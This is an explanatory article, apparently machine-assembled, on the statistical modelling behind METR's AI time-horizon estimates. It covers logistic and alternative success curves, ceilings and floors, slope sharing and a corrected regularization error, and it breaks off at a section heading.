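# The shape of the success curve in AI time horizon estimates: link functions, floors and ceilings, and success that does not fall steadily with task length

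## How a time horizon is read off a success curve

The time horizon of an AI agent measures how long a task it can complete, counted in the time the task takes a person. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it run commands, edit files and otherwise act. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They estimated that the 50% horizon of the leading agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. Their chart of horizons against release dates became one of the best known in AI. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026)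 recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

METR estimates an agent's time horizon from the agent's successes and failures on a couple of hundred tasks. It fits a success curve, which gives the agent's chance of success as a function of how long a task takes a human. The horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50%. Whoever fits the curve must first choose its general shape, and statisticians inside and outside METR have proposed several alternatives to the usual one.

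A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people. A series of short tasks also does not count as one long task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which METR would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

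### Tasks, human times and runs

Each task comes with written instructions, often some starting files, and a program that scores the result. To find out how long a task takes a person, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it and times them. They have about five years of experience on average but know little about the particular project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of the code's maintainer.

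The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times are roughly log-normal, meaning that they differ by ratios more than by fixed numbers of minutes. They left out failed attempts, partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI agents, such as giving up early to move on to a task with better expected pay. They acknowledge that leaving out failures makes the human times too short, especially for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

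In the version of the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% of the tasks have no usable human timing, so an expert's estimate is used instead. The standard fit treats both measured and estimated times as exact. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

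The agent attempts each task about eight times in the original study and six times in METR's current routine, starting fresh each time. Each run is scored as a pass or a fail. When a task is scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance and counts any score above it as a pass.

The suite has gone through several versions. The first, TH1.0, had 170 tasks, and in January 2026 METR (2026) released TH1.1, with 228. They run from about one second of human time to about 30 hours and come from three collections:

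- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplies 66 single-step questions that take a person from one to 30 seconds, some multiple-choice and some fill-in-the-blank. METR wrote them so that it could measure early systems such as GPT-2, which fail at everything longer.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from about a minute upwards.
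- RE-Bench supplies five machine learning research problems. People had a fixed eight hours for each of these, so METR assigns all of them a human time of eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

TH1.1 has little data on long tasks. It includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for only five of them. METR warns on its results page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

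In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's next version, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2 adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The formula

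For one agent, write $t$ for the human time of a task and $p$ for the chance that the agent succeeds. Kwa and colleagues fit

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit has two unknowns per agent, $h$ and $\beta$. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as log human time grows.

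Putting the bracket into the exponential removes the logarithms. Since $e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)} = (t/h)^\beta$, the same curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}.$$

Statisticians know this as the log-logistic curve. To find the human time at which the agent succeeds with some other probability $p$, one solves for $t$. A research note that METR published in March 2026 states the result:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

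For the 80% horizon the bracket is $1/0.8 - 1 = 1/4$.

An agent with a 50% horizon of $h = 480$ minutes and a slope of $\beta = 0.8$ has an 80% horizon of $480 \times (1/4)^{1.25}$, or about 85 minutes. With the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 202 minutes at a slope of 1.6 and 15 minutes at a slope of 0.4. A slope of 0.8 is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The ratio between the two horizons is $4^{1/\beta}$, so this finding corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1.

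Here is the success rate that the formula gives this agent at the human times of five example tasks from the original paper.

| Human time | Task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names | 99.9% |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 99.3% |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 96% |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, inferring the rules from examples | 85% |
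| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom GPU code | 50% |

### Odds, links and slopes

The formula is easier to reason about in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the log-logistic form, the odds are $(h/t)^\beta$, so each doubling of human time multiplies them by $2^{-\beta}$, which is 0.57 for the agent in the worked example. Its odds are 1.74 to 1 at four hours, even at eight hours, and 0.57 to 1 at sixteen hours.

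Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log h - \beta \log t.$$

The left-hand side is the logit of $p$. The logit is a link function, meaning that it turns a probability into a quantity we can model as linear in log human time. A probability cannot follow a straight line for long because it has to stay between 0 and 1, whereas the logit can take any value. Other link functions also do this but give success curves of different shapes. The probit, which comes from the normal distribution, gives a curve that looks much like the logistic one but gets close to its limits sooner. The complementary log-log link gives a lopsided curve that approaches one limit faster than the other.

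Slopes from different papers may not be directly comparable, because their size depends on the base of the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian write the same straight line with base-2 logarithms, so their $\beta$ is the fall in log odds per doubling of human time. The worked agent has a slope of 0.55 in their units.

### Scoring a curve against the data

Fitting a curve, or comparing two curves, requires a score for how far a predicted probability was from the actual outcome. Two scores are commonly used here, and lower is better for both.

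The log loss of a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. For the agent in the worked example, the curve gives an 84% chance of passing a one-hour task. If the agent passes, the log loss is $-\ln 0.84 = 0.17$ and the Brier score is $0.16^2 = 0.03$. If it fails, the log loss is 1.84 and the Brier score is 0.71. Over eight such runs with seven passes, the log loss averages 0.38 and the Brier score 0.11. An uninformed forecast of 50% for every run would have scored 0.69 and 0.25.

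The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. But log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the agent fails a one-minute task that the curve gave it a 99.3% chance of completing, the Brier score is 0.99, just below its maximum of 1. The log loss is 4.9, and it would be 7.3 for a failure on the three-second task. Because log loss has no upper limit, a few failures on trivial tasks can greatly change a curve fitted with it.

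METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that minimize the weighted total of log loss over all tasks, with less weight on tasks that resemble each other. The suite is divided into 79 task families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and each task in a family of $n$ gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Low error on the tasks used to fit a curve is weak evidence for that curve, because a sufficiently flexible curve can fit the noise in any dataset. Both METR and Nguyen and Fithian therefore compare curves by their error on held-out tasks. They set aside whole task families, fit the curves to the rest, and score the predictions on the families they set aside. Holding out single tasks would be too lenient, because the remaining data would often include a near-copy of the held-out task.

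### What the fit borrows from educational testing

The fit takes its form from item response theory, a set of statistical models that test designers use to grade people and questions together. In the standard two-parameter version, the chance that a person with ability $\eta$ answers a question correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{question}}(\eta_{\text{person}} - \alpha_{\text{question}})\big),$$

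where $\alpha$ is the question's difficulty and $\beta$ is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger candidates. The designer knows none of these numbers beforehand and estimates all of them from the table of right and wrong answers. A question turns out to be difficult because many people, including able ones, got it wrong.

Kwa and colleagues set each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time instead of estimating it from the agents' results. Because difficulty is in log minutes, ability is too, so $\eta$ becomes $\log h$ and the horizon $h$ is in minutes. They also fit a slope for each agent instead of each task. This requires fewer parameters, since Nguyen and Fithian's data cover 26 agents and 228 tasks, and it allows METR to fit each agent separately. Adding a new agent therefore doesn't change the existing horizons, whereas adding a test-taker to an ordinary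 item response model can change the difficulty estimates and, with them, everyone else's estimated ability.

Two tasks with the same human time get the same predicted success rate, however differently agents perform on them. For example, METR's results page reports a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at that length therefore largely reflects the mix of tasks, rather than an even chance of success on each one.

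Changing the slope can change which agent looks more capable. In the standard item response model, with positive slopes, a more able person has a better chance on every question. But when each agent has its own slope, two success curves can cross, and the ranking then depends on the success rate chosen. For example, an agent with a slope of 0.5 and a 50% horizon of 600 minutes has a longer 50% horizon than the worked agent, but its 80% horizon is only 37.5 minutes, less than half of the worked agent's 85.

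### What the curve takes for granted

Because the log-logistic curve has only two adjustable parameters, much about it is fixed before it is fitted to data. Four of its properties matter for the comparison with other curves.

The curve is symmetric in log time, so the chance of success at $h/k$ equals the chance of failure at $kh$. The agent in the worked example, whose $h$ is eight hours, succeeds 64% of the time at four hours and fails 64% of the time at sixteen. Its 20% horizon must be the same multiple of eight hours that eight hours is of its 80% horizon, which puts it at about 45 hours. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take about 30 hours, so the 20% horizon is an extrapolation. Results on much shorter tasks strongly affect it, because the same slope governs both ends of the curve.

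The curve has a ceiling (upper asymptote) of 1, which is the success rate it approaches as tasks get very short. For the agent in the worked example, the formula predicts about one failure in 1,500 attempts at a three-second task. If an agent sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to length, such as a misread instruction or a fault in the task itself, the true ceiling is lower. An agent with a ceiling below 80% would have no 80% horizon.

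At the other end, the curve has a floor, or lower asymptote, of 0, which is the success rate it approaches on very long tasks. Guessing can raise this floor. Kwa and colleagues point out that some SWAA questions are multiple-choice, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and that item response models have an optional third parameter for this. They left the parameter out because it affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The curve can approach 0 slowly. For a task of 167 working hours, about a month, the formula still gives the agent in the worked example an 8% chance of success.

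The last assumption is that success falls steadily with human time. Unlike the other three, it is part of what the definition of a horizon relies on. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon at a given success rate as the inverse of the success curve, and they require the curve to be strictly decreasing so that the inverse exists. If an agent's success dropped below 50% at ten minutes, rose back above it at an hour and then dropped again, three human times would qualify as its 50% horizon. The log-logistic formula rules this out for any positive slope, whatever the results look like. It is also stricter than the definition requires, because each doubling of human time must cut the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Kwa and colleagues judged the fit of their own curves "fairly good", except for a jump in success rates between the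 SWAA and HCAST tasks.

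## The case for the two-parameter logistic curve

Fixing most of the curve's shape in advance helps when data are scarce. With only two parameters to estimate, the fit can use all of an agent's results, including those on tasks far from its horizon, to locate the point where success crosses 50%. A method that uses only tasks near the horizon has far less data. This matters most for the strongest agents, whose horizons lie where TH1.1 has only a few dozen tasks.

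If the slope is known, the information that one attempt gives about the horizon is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. For the earlier example of an agent with an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, an attempt at a one-hour task gives 54% as much information about the horizon as an attempt at an eight-hour task, and an attempt at a 15-minute task gives 22% as much. The logistic curve can therefore use tasks much shorter than the horizon to help estimate it. One independent analyst instead re-estimated the horizons with local regression, which uses only the tasks close to each candidate length, and got somewhat wider confidence intervals.

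Borrowing information from distant tasks helps only if the logistic shape is roughly right. It seems to be right over most of the suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of tasks for AI agents is close to linear in log human time, except between two and 30 minutes. The curve can still fit individual agents badly. The critique *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no successes on tasks of two to four hours. Those failures pulled its curve below the 95% confidence intervals for its success rates on tasks between 30 minutes and two hours. But the two-to-four-hour range held only six tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so they are weak evidence about four-hour tasks in general. A more flexible curve would have followed those six tasks more closely.

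Readers can look for such misfits on METR's results page, which plots each agent's tasks beside its fitted curve. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also has an appendix on time horizon diagnostics.

### A contest between agent and task

METR took the logistic form from educational testing, where it is a convention. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton offered a reason why the curve might really be logistic.

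In a Bradley–Terry model, each contestant has a strength, and the odds that A beats B are the ratio of A's strength to B's. Elo ratings in chess are rescaled logarithms of such strengths. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Hilton, compared the model to a raffle in which each player puts one ticket in a hat for each unit of strength and a single draw picks the winner.

Hilton models each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include a very hard one. Hilton approximates the difficulty of the whole task by that of its hardest subtask. The model assigns the task $n_T$ random numbers from some continuous distribution and the agent $n_A$ random numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its largest number exceeds the task's largest.

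The shape of the distribution turns out not to matter. All $n_A + n_T$ numbers come from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the largest of all. The chance that the largest belongs to the agent is therefore

$$p = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_T}.$$

Now assume that $n_T$ is proportional to human time $t$, and write $h$ for the human time at which the task would draw as many numbers as the agent. Then

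$$p = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h},$$

which is the log-logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1. METR's code uses base-2 logarithms, so there the predicted coefficient is $-\ln 2$, or about $-0.69$ per doubling of human time. Each doubling halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours and a 90% horizon of 53 minutes.

This is a sharper prediction than the standard fit makes, because the standard fit leaves the slope free. Hilton ran METR's code on 14 AI systems and on the people who had attempted the tasks. Some of the results:

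| Who attempted the tasks | Coefficient per doubling | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton's prediction | −0.69 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.49 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.65 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −0.78 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4 (0314) | −0.56 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | −0.57 | 0.82 |
| o1 | −0.51 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.55 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.70 | 1.01 |
| Humans | −0.39 | 0.56 |

The 14 AI slopes average 0.86, and 12 of them are below 1. Hilton expected slopes somewhat below 1, because errors in the human times flatten the curve. If some tasks labelled as four hours long really take one hour and others take sixteen, the success rate at four hours mixes easy and hard tasks, so success changes more gradually with the labelled length than with the true length.

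Errors in task length are large enough to lower the measured slope noticeably. METR estimated in a March 2026 research note that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If every task had an error of the first size, a true slope of 1 would be measured as roughly 0.91, and with errors of the second size, as roughly 0.85. Averaging several timed attempts is more accurate than using one, so these errors probably explain only part of the shortfall. Hilton's slopes also predate METR's correction of a fitting error that made every curve slightly too shallow.

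The human slope of 0.56 is much further from the prediction. People's habit of giving up early may account for some of the gap, but Hilton's argument does not explain it.

In Ord's rival account, an agent faces a constant risk of failure throughout a task, which gives exponential decay instead of a logistic curve. Ord liked the idea of subtasks with random difficulties but found it odd to compare only the two highest numbers. Ord suggested it would be more natural to make the agent pass the subtasks one by one, each with its own chance of success. Hilton acknowledges leaving out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one, but objects that the constant-risk account leaves out recovery from small errors.

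An ideal model would probably allow longer tasks to have both more subtasks and harder ones. Hilton thinks the data are too noisy to estimate the extra parameters this would take, and recommends two-parameter logistic curves for now. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The slopes are close enough to 1 to make the contest a plausible mechanism, but slopes near 1 could easily arise in other ways. The derivation provides a possible rationale for the logistic form and a reason to expect similar slopes from different agents on the same suite.

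### Probit and Cauchy curves

Other symmetric curves can be derived just as simply. Suppose that an agent succeeds on every task whose difficulty is below its ability, and that human time $t$ measures difficulty imperfectly. The log difficulty of a task is then $\log t$ plus some noise, and the agent succeeds when this sum is below $\log h$, so the distribution of the noise determines the success curve.

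If the noise is normal with standard deviation $s$, the result is the probit curve,

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\log h - \log t}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Noise from a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has somewhat thicker tails, gives the usual curve. Noise from a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are far more common, gives

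$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

This view fits the data in one respect, because an agent's repeated attempts at a task usually all pass or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found this in 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and succeeded with the fitted probabilities.

The table below compares the three curves, each set to pass through the same two points: 50% success at eight hours and 80% at 85 minutes.

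| Human time | Probit | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 99.9996% | 99.93% | 95.7% |
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93.6% |
| 15 minutes | 95.4% | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| 1 hour | 84.4% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| 4 hours | 63.2% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| 30 hours | 26.0% | 25.8% | 24.2% |

Between success rates of 10% and 90%, the probit and logistic curves stay within one percentage point of each other. Even on 15-minute tasks, where they differ by 1.3 points, telling them apart would take over a thousand independent attempts. TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths, and repeated attempts at one task are far from independent.

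The curves differ more in relative terms at the extremes, but both predict very few failures on the shortest tasks and, for a weak agent, very few successes on the longest. Suppose this agent made eight attempts at each of the 66 SWAA questions, and each question took a person three seconds. The logistic curve implies 0.3 failures in the 528 attempts, and the probit curve implies practically none. If a weaker agent had a 50% horizon of five minutes and the same slope, and attempted 31 eight-hour tasks once each, it would pass an average of 0.8 tasks under the logistic curve and 0.4 under the probit.

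If an agent fails several trivial questions, the logistic and probit curves both fit poorly, the probit more so. The Cauchy curve implies about 23 failures in the same 528 attempts, so data on short tasks can distinguish it from the other two. METR included the Cauchy curve among the alternatives in its March note because agents do occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. METR did not try a probit, and would have learned little from one on this suite.

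The choice between logit and probit is mostly a matter of convenience. The logistic curve has a simple formula for the horizon at any success rate, and its slope can be interpreted directly in terms of odds. The probit has neither advantage, but it would be the natural choice if we had good reason to think the noise in difficulty was normally distributed.

### The regularization error

Until March 3, 2026, METR was not fitting quite the curve it had described. Instead of simply minimizing the weighted log loss, its code maximized

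$$C\cdot\ell(h,\beta) - \beta^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the weighted log-likelihood, or minus the total log loss, and $C$ was set to 10. Statisticians call such a penalty regularization. They often use it to keep a flexible model from chasing noise, by making extreme parameter values costly. Here the penalty pulled every slope towards zero, the value at which task length would have no effect on success at all. There was no good reason to pull in that direction, and the curves came out slightly too shallow.

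A shallower curve lowers the 80% horizon of nearly every agent, because success starts to fall at shorter task lengths. The effect on the 50% horizon depends on how the agent's horizon compares with the task lengths in the suite. The penalty applied only to the slope, so the predicted successes still had to add up to the observed total. For a strong agent, flattening the curve removes predicted successes on the many tasks shorter than its horizon, and the fit restores the total by lengthening the horizon. For a weak agent, flattening adds predicted successes on the many tasks longer than its horizon, so the fit shortens the horizon.

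Suppose a suite's tasks are spread evenly in log time from one second to 30 hours. If the slope of the agent with the eight-hour horizon flattens from 0.8 to 0.7 while its expected number of successes stays the same, its 50% horizon rises to about 9.3 hours and its 80% horizon falls from 85 minutes to 77.

METR reports the same pattern in its real results. Correcting the error lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%. It had less effect on the 50% horizons of earlier agents but more on their 80% horizons. METR kept the penalty in the code because removing it would have been awkward, but raised $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

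The correction was small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally.

The mistake was in the fitting procedure, so it is not evidence against the logistic curve. But it showed how much a strong agent's horizon depends on the slope. When few tasks are longer than the horizon, shorter tasks mostly determine the slope, and the fit applies that slope beyond the 50% point too.

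### One slope or many

The error also led METR to a better-motivated version of the same idea. If slopes estimated from a couple of hundred tasks are noisy, it makes sense to pull them towards each other instead of towards zero. METR tried this and found that predictions on held-out tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger. At the limit, every agent has the same slope:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \beta(\log h_j - \log t),$$

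where $j$ labels the agent and $\beta$ no longer depends on it. With 26 agents, this takes 27 parameters instead of 52.

The shared slope did best of all the curves METR compared in that exercise, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed its advantage over separate slopes on 11 of their 12 held-out measures. They use it as the baseline for their own proposals. The improvement means that, with this amount of data, estimating each agent's slope separately causes more error than treating the slopes as equal, though the true slopes may still differ.

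A shared slope is consistent with Hilton's argument, which implies that all agents have similar slopes on a given set of tasks, even if noise keeps those slopes below 1. The slopes Hilton obtained also show no steady trend from older to newer systems, rising from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5 and then falling to 0.81 for the first GPT-4.

A shared slope also keeps success curves from crossing, so the agent with the longer 50% horizon has the longer horizon at every other success rate too. This makes rankings simpler, but the 80% horizon no longer provides separate information about an agent. If the shared slope is 0.8, every agent's 80% horizon is its 50% horizon divided by 5.7. Such a fit cannot show whether new agents have become more dependable on short tasks relative to their 50% horizons.

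Sharing $\beta$ across agents also has a practical drawback, because each new agent slightly changes the estimate and so shifts every published horizon. METR could avoid this by fixing the slope at a value estimated once, but it would then have to decide when to revise that value. The TH1.1 horizons on METR's results page come from separate fits.

The evidence favors the shared slope for forecasting success on new tasks. Separate slopes are still useful for checking whether agents differ, but a small difference between two slopes is weak evidence that the agents do.

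### Does the trend depend on the curve?

*How to game the METR plot* also questions whether METR should assume a logistic curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many curves fit the results reasonably well and that the exponential growth in horizons does not depend on the choice of curve. To demonstrate this, the employee fitted straight lines to success rates against log human time. Some fitted very badly and the error bars became huge, but the horizons still grew exponentially.

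According to the employee, the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly in log time and agents' average scores on them have been rising roughly linearly. It also helps that agents consistently do worse on longer tasks, which makes a single number a reasonable summary of their performance.

TH1.1 runs from about one second to about 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If its tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, and an agent's success curve were symmetric and fell from near 1 to near 0 within them, the agent's average score would equal the share of the doublings below its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon would then add about six percentage points to the score. So if successive agents' scores rose by six points every few months, their horizons would double every few months, whether the curve was logistic, probit or a straight line. A lopsided curve would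 make all the horizons too long or too short by the same factor, which would not change the doubling time.

The critic replied that a straight line in log time is not very different from a logistic curve, so the test was not severe. The local regression mentioned earlier is a harder test because it does not impose one shape on the whole range. It gave a similar trend, and the critic moved towards the view that the trend does not depend much on the logistic fit.

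METR fits a logistic curve to each agent and then fits a trend line to the resulting horizons. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, calls this two-step procedure good modelling that gets the main story right. But it finds that four growth trajectories fit the TH1.1 data about equally well and lead to very different forecasts. Agreement about the past trend, whether across success curves or across trajectories, is therefore not much help in forecasting.

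The calculation also works only if an agent's success rate falls close to zero before the tasks run out. The suite's tasks take up to 30 hours, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon still has a success rate well above zero at that length. Its average score therefore no longer determines its horizon without further assumptions about the curve. This makes the employee's argument strong for the growth of horizons through 2025 but weaker for the most recent points, where a different curve could change the apparent pace.

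## The case for a ceiling and a floor

In almost any real test, a strong candidate sometimes gets a trivial question wrong, and a weak one sometimes gets a hard question right. The two-parameter curve gives both events a very low probability. Educational testers dealt with both problems decades ago by adding a parameter for each. For time horizons, failures on easy tasks matter more, because a few of them can change a strong agent's estimated horizon by hours.

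### Guessing and slips in school tests

The statistician Allan Birnbaum introduced the three-parameter logistic model in 1968 to deal with guessing. A candidate who doesn't know the answer to a question still gets it right with probability $c$, so the chance of a correct answer is

$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\eta-\alpha)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the candidate's ability and $\alpha$ the question's difficulty, as before. However weak the candidate, $p$ stays above the floor $c$. On a question with four options $c$ should be about 0.25, though it is often lower in practice because well-written wrong answers attract weak candidates.

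Barton and Lord added a ceiling in 1981. They were worried about able students who make a clerical error on an easy question. The three-parameter model treats such an error as nearly impossible for an able student, so a single one can sharply lower the student's estimated ability. Replacing the upper limit of 1 with a slightly smaller number $d$ gives the four-parameter model:

$$p = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\eta-\alpha)\big).$$

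Barton and Lord tried ceilings of 0.99 and 0.98 on several large tests. They found that the ability estimates hardly changed, and advised against using the extra parameter.

Both models give each question its own $c$, because some questions are easier to guess than others. A success curve with a ceiling and a floor instead gives each agent a single $c$ and a single $d$ for all tasks. This change causes some of the difficulties below.

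### Horizons with a ceiling and a floor

Written in terms of human time, the four-parameter curve is

$$p = c + \frac{d-c}{1+(t/h)^\beta}.$$

To find the horizon at success rate $p$, subtract $c$ from both sides and rearrange:

$$1+(t/h)^\beta = \frac{d-c}{p-c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (t/h)^\beta = \frac{d-p}{p-c}.$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{d-p}{p-c}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $c = 0$ and $d = 1$, this is the ordinary curve. Otherwise, $h$ is the human time at which success is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, rather than the 50% horizon.

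The agent from the earlier examples has $h = 480$ minutes and $\beta = 0.8$. Giving it a floor of 0.02 and a ceiling of 0.95 lowers its 50% horizon from 480 minutes to $480 \times (0.45/0.48)^{1.25}$, or about 443 minutes, and its 80% horizon from 85 minutes to $480 \times (0.15/0.78)^{1.25}$, or about 61 minutes. The next table varies only the ceiling.

| Ceiling | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
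| 1.00 | 505 minutes | 88 minutes |
| 0.95 | 443 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 0.90 | 382 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 0.85 | 323 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 0.81 | 278 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 0.75 | 212 minutes | none |

The 80% horizon shrinks towards zero as the ceiling falls towards 80%. If the ceiling is below 80%, $d - p$ is negative and the equation has no solution, because the agent doesn't reach 80% at any task length. Similarly, an agent with a floor above 20% would have no 20% horizon, however long the tasks.

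Thomas Kwa applied this reasoning to very high success rates in a January 2026 METR note on the limitations of time horizons. If broken tasks or wrong labels capped scores at 98%, every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. Kwa estimated that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% faulty. Even then, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three of the 300.

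The table keeps $h$ and $\beta$ fixed as the ceiling changes. In practice, adding a ceiling means refitting the curve, which changes both parameters. The 80% horizon can then rise instead of falling, because a curve with a ceiling doesn't have to be shallow to account for failures on easy tasks.

### How a few easy failures flatten the curve

In its March 2026 note, METR illustrates how heavily log loss penalizes confident mistakes with an agent that passes only 90% of a set of tasks for which the curve predicted 99.9%. The average log loss on those tasks is 0.69, about the same as for a forecast of 50% on every run. A forecast of 90% would have scored 0.33. But a two-parameter curve can't lower its forecast for the easy tasks without becoming shallower or shifting to a shorter horizon, and either change alters its forecasts for the other tasks.

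The effect of a single run on the slope comes from differentiating its log loss with respect to $\beta$:

$$(p - S)\,\ln(h/t),$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A positive value pulls the slope down, a negative value pushes it up, and at the best fit the weighted values add up to zero.

For the agent with the eight-hour horizon, a failure on a three-second task pulls the slope down by 9.2, compared with 0.44 for a failure on a four-hour task. The short task counts for more mostly because it is much further from the horizon in log time, and partly because the failure is more surprising. A success on the three-second task pushes the slope up by 0.006, so it takes about 1,500 successes to offset one failure.

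Failures on tasks longer than the horizon also push the slope up, but TH1.1 has no tasks much longer than a strong agent's horizon. For this agent, a failure on a 30-hour task pushes the slope up by 0.34. Twenty-seven such failures would be needed to offset the failure on the three-second task.

Alexander Barry, who wrote the March note, tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, then the agent with the longest 50% horizon. He changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and fitted the curve again. Although this improved the agent's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. These horizons imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

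The 50% horizon fell because the earlier curve had been too shallow, and the regularization error had raised the horizon in the same way. Among the agents Barry tested, only Opus 4.6 had a much shorter 50% horizon after the change, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

The test probably exaggerates the effect of a ceiling. A curve with a nine-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9 still predicts a failure rate of about 4% on 15-minute tasks. Barry removed every failure below that length, including some that the ordinary curve predicts as well as any careless slips.

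An earlier comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows a similar pattern. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that Opus 4.5 had an unusually shallow slope, 0.40 per doubling of human time against 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On TH1.0, METR gave them 50% horizons of 289 and 173 minutes, respectively. A reader of the post put the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon at 10.6 for Opus 4.5 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Those ratios imply 80% horizons of about 27 and 32 minutes, so Opus 4.5 has the longer 50% horizon but the shorter 80% horizon.

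The same reader suspected that Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon because of surprisingly poor results on some much shorter tasks, and the post's author associated its curve with slightly worse reliability on short tasks. Barry's test on TH1.1 gives limited support to this explanation, since counting the short-task failures as successes did not greatly reduce the model's 50% horizon. The shallow slope may have had other causes, or the fit may have depended on particular tasks in the older suite.

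### A fixed ceiling of 0.995

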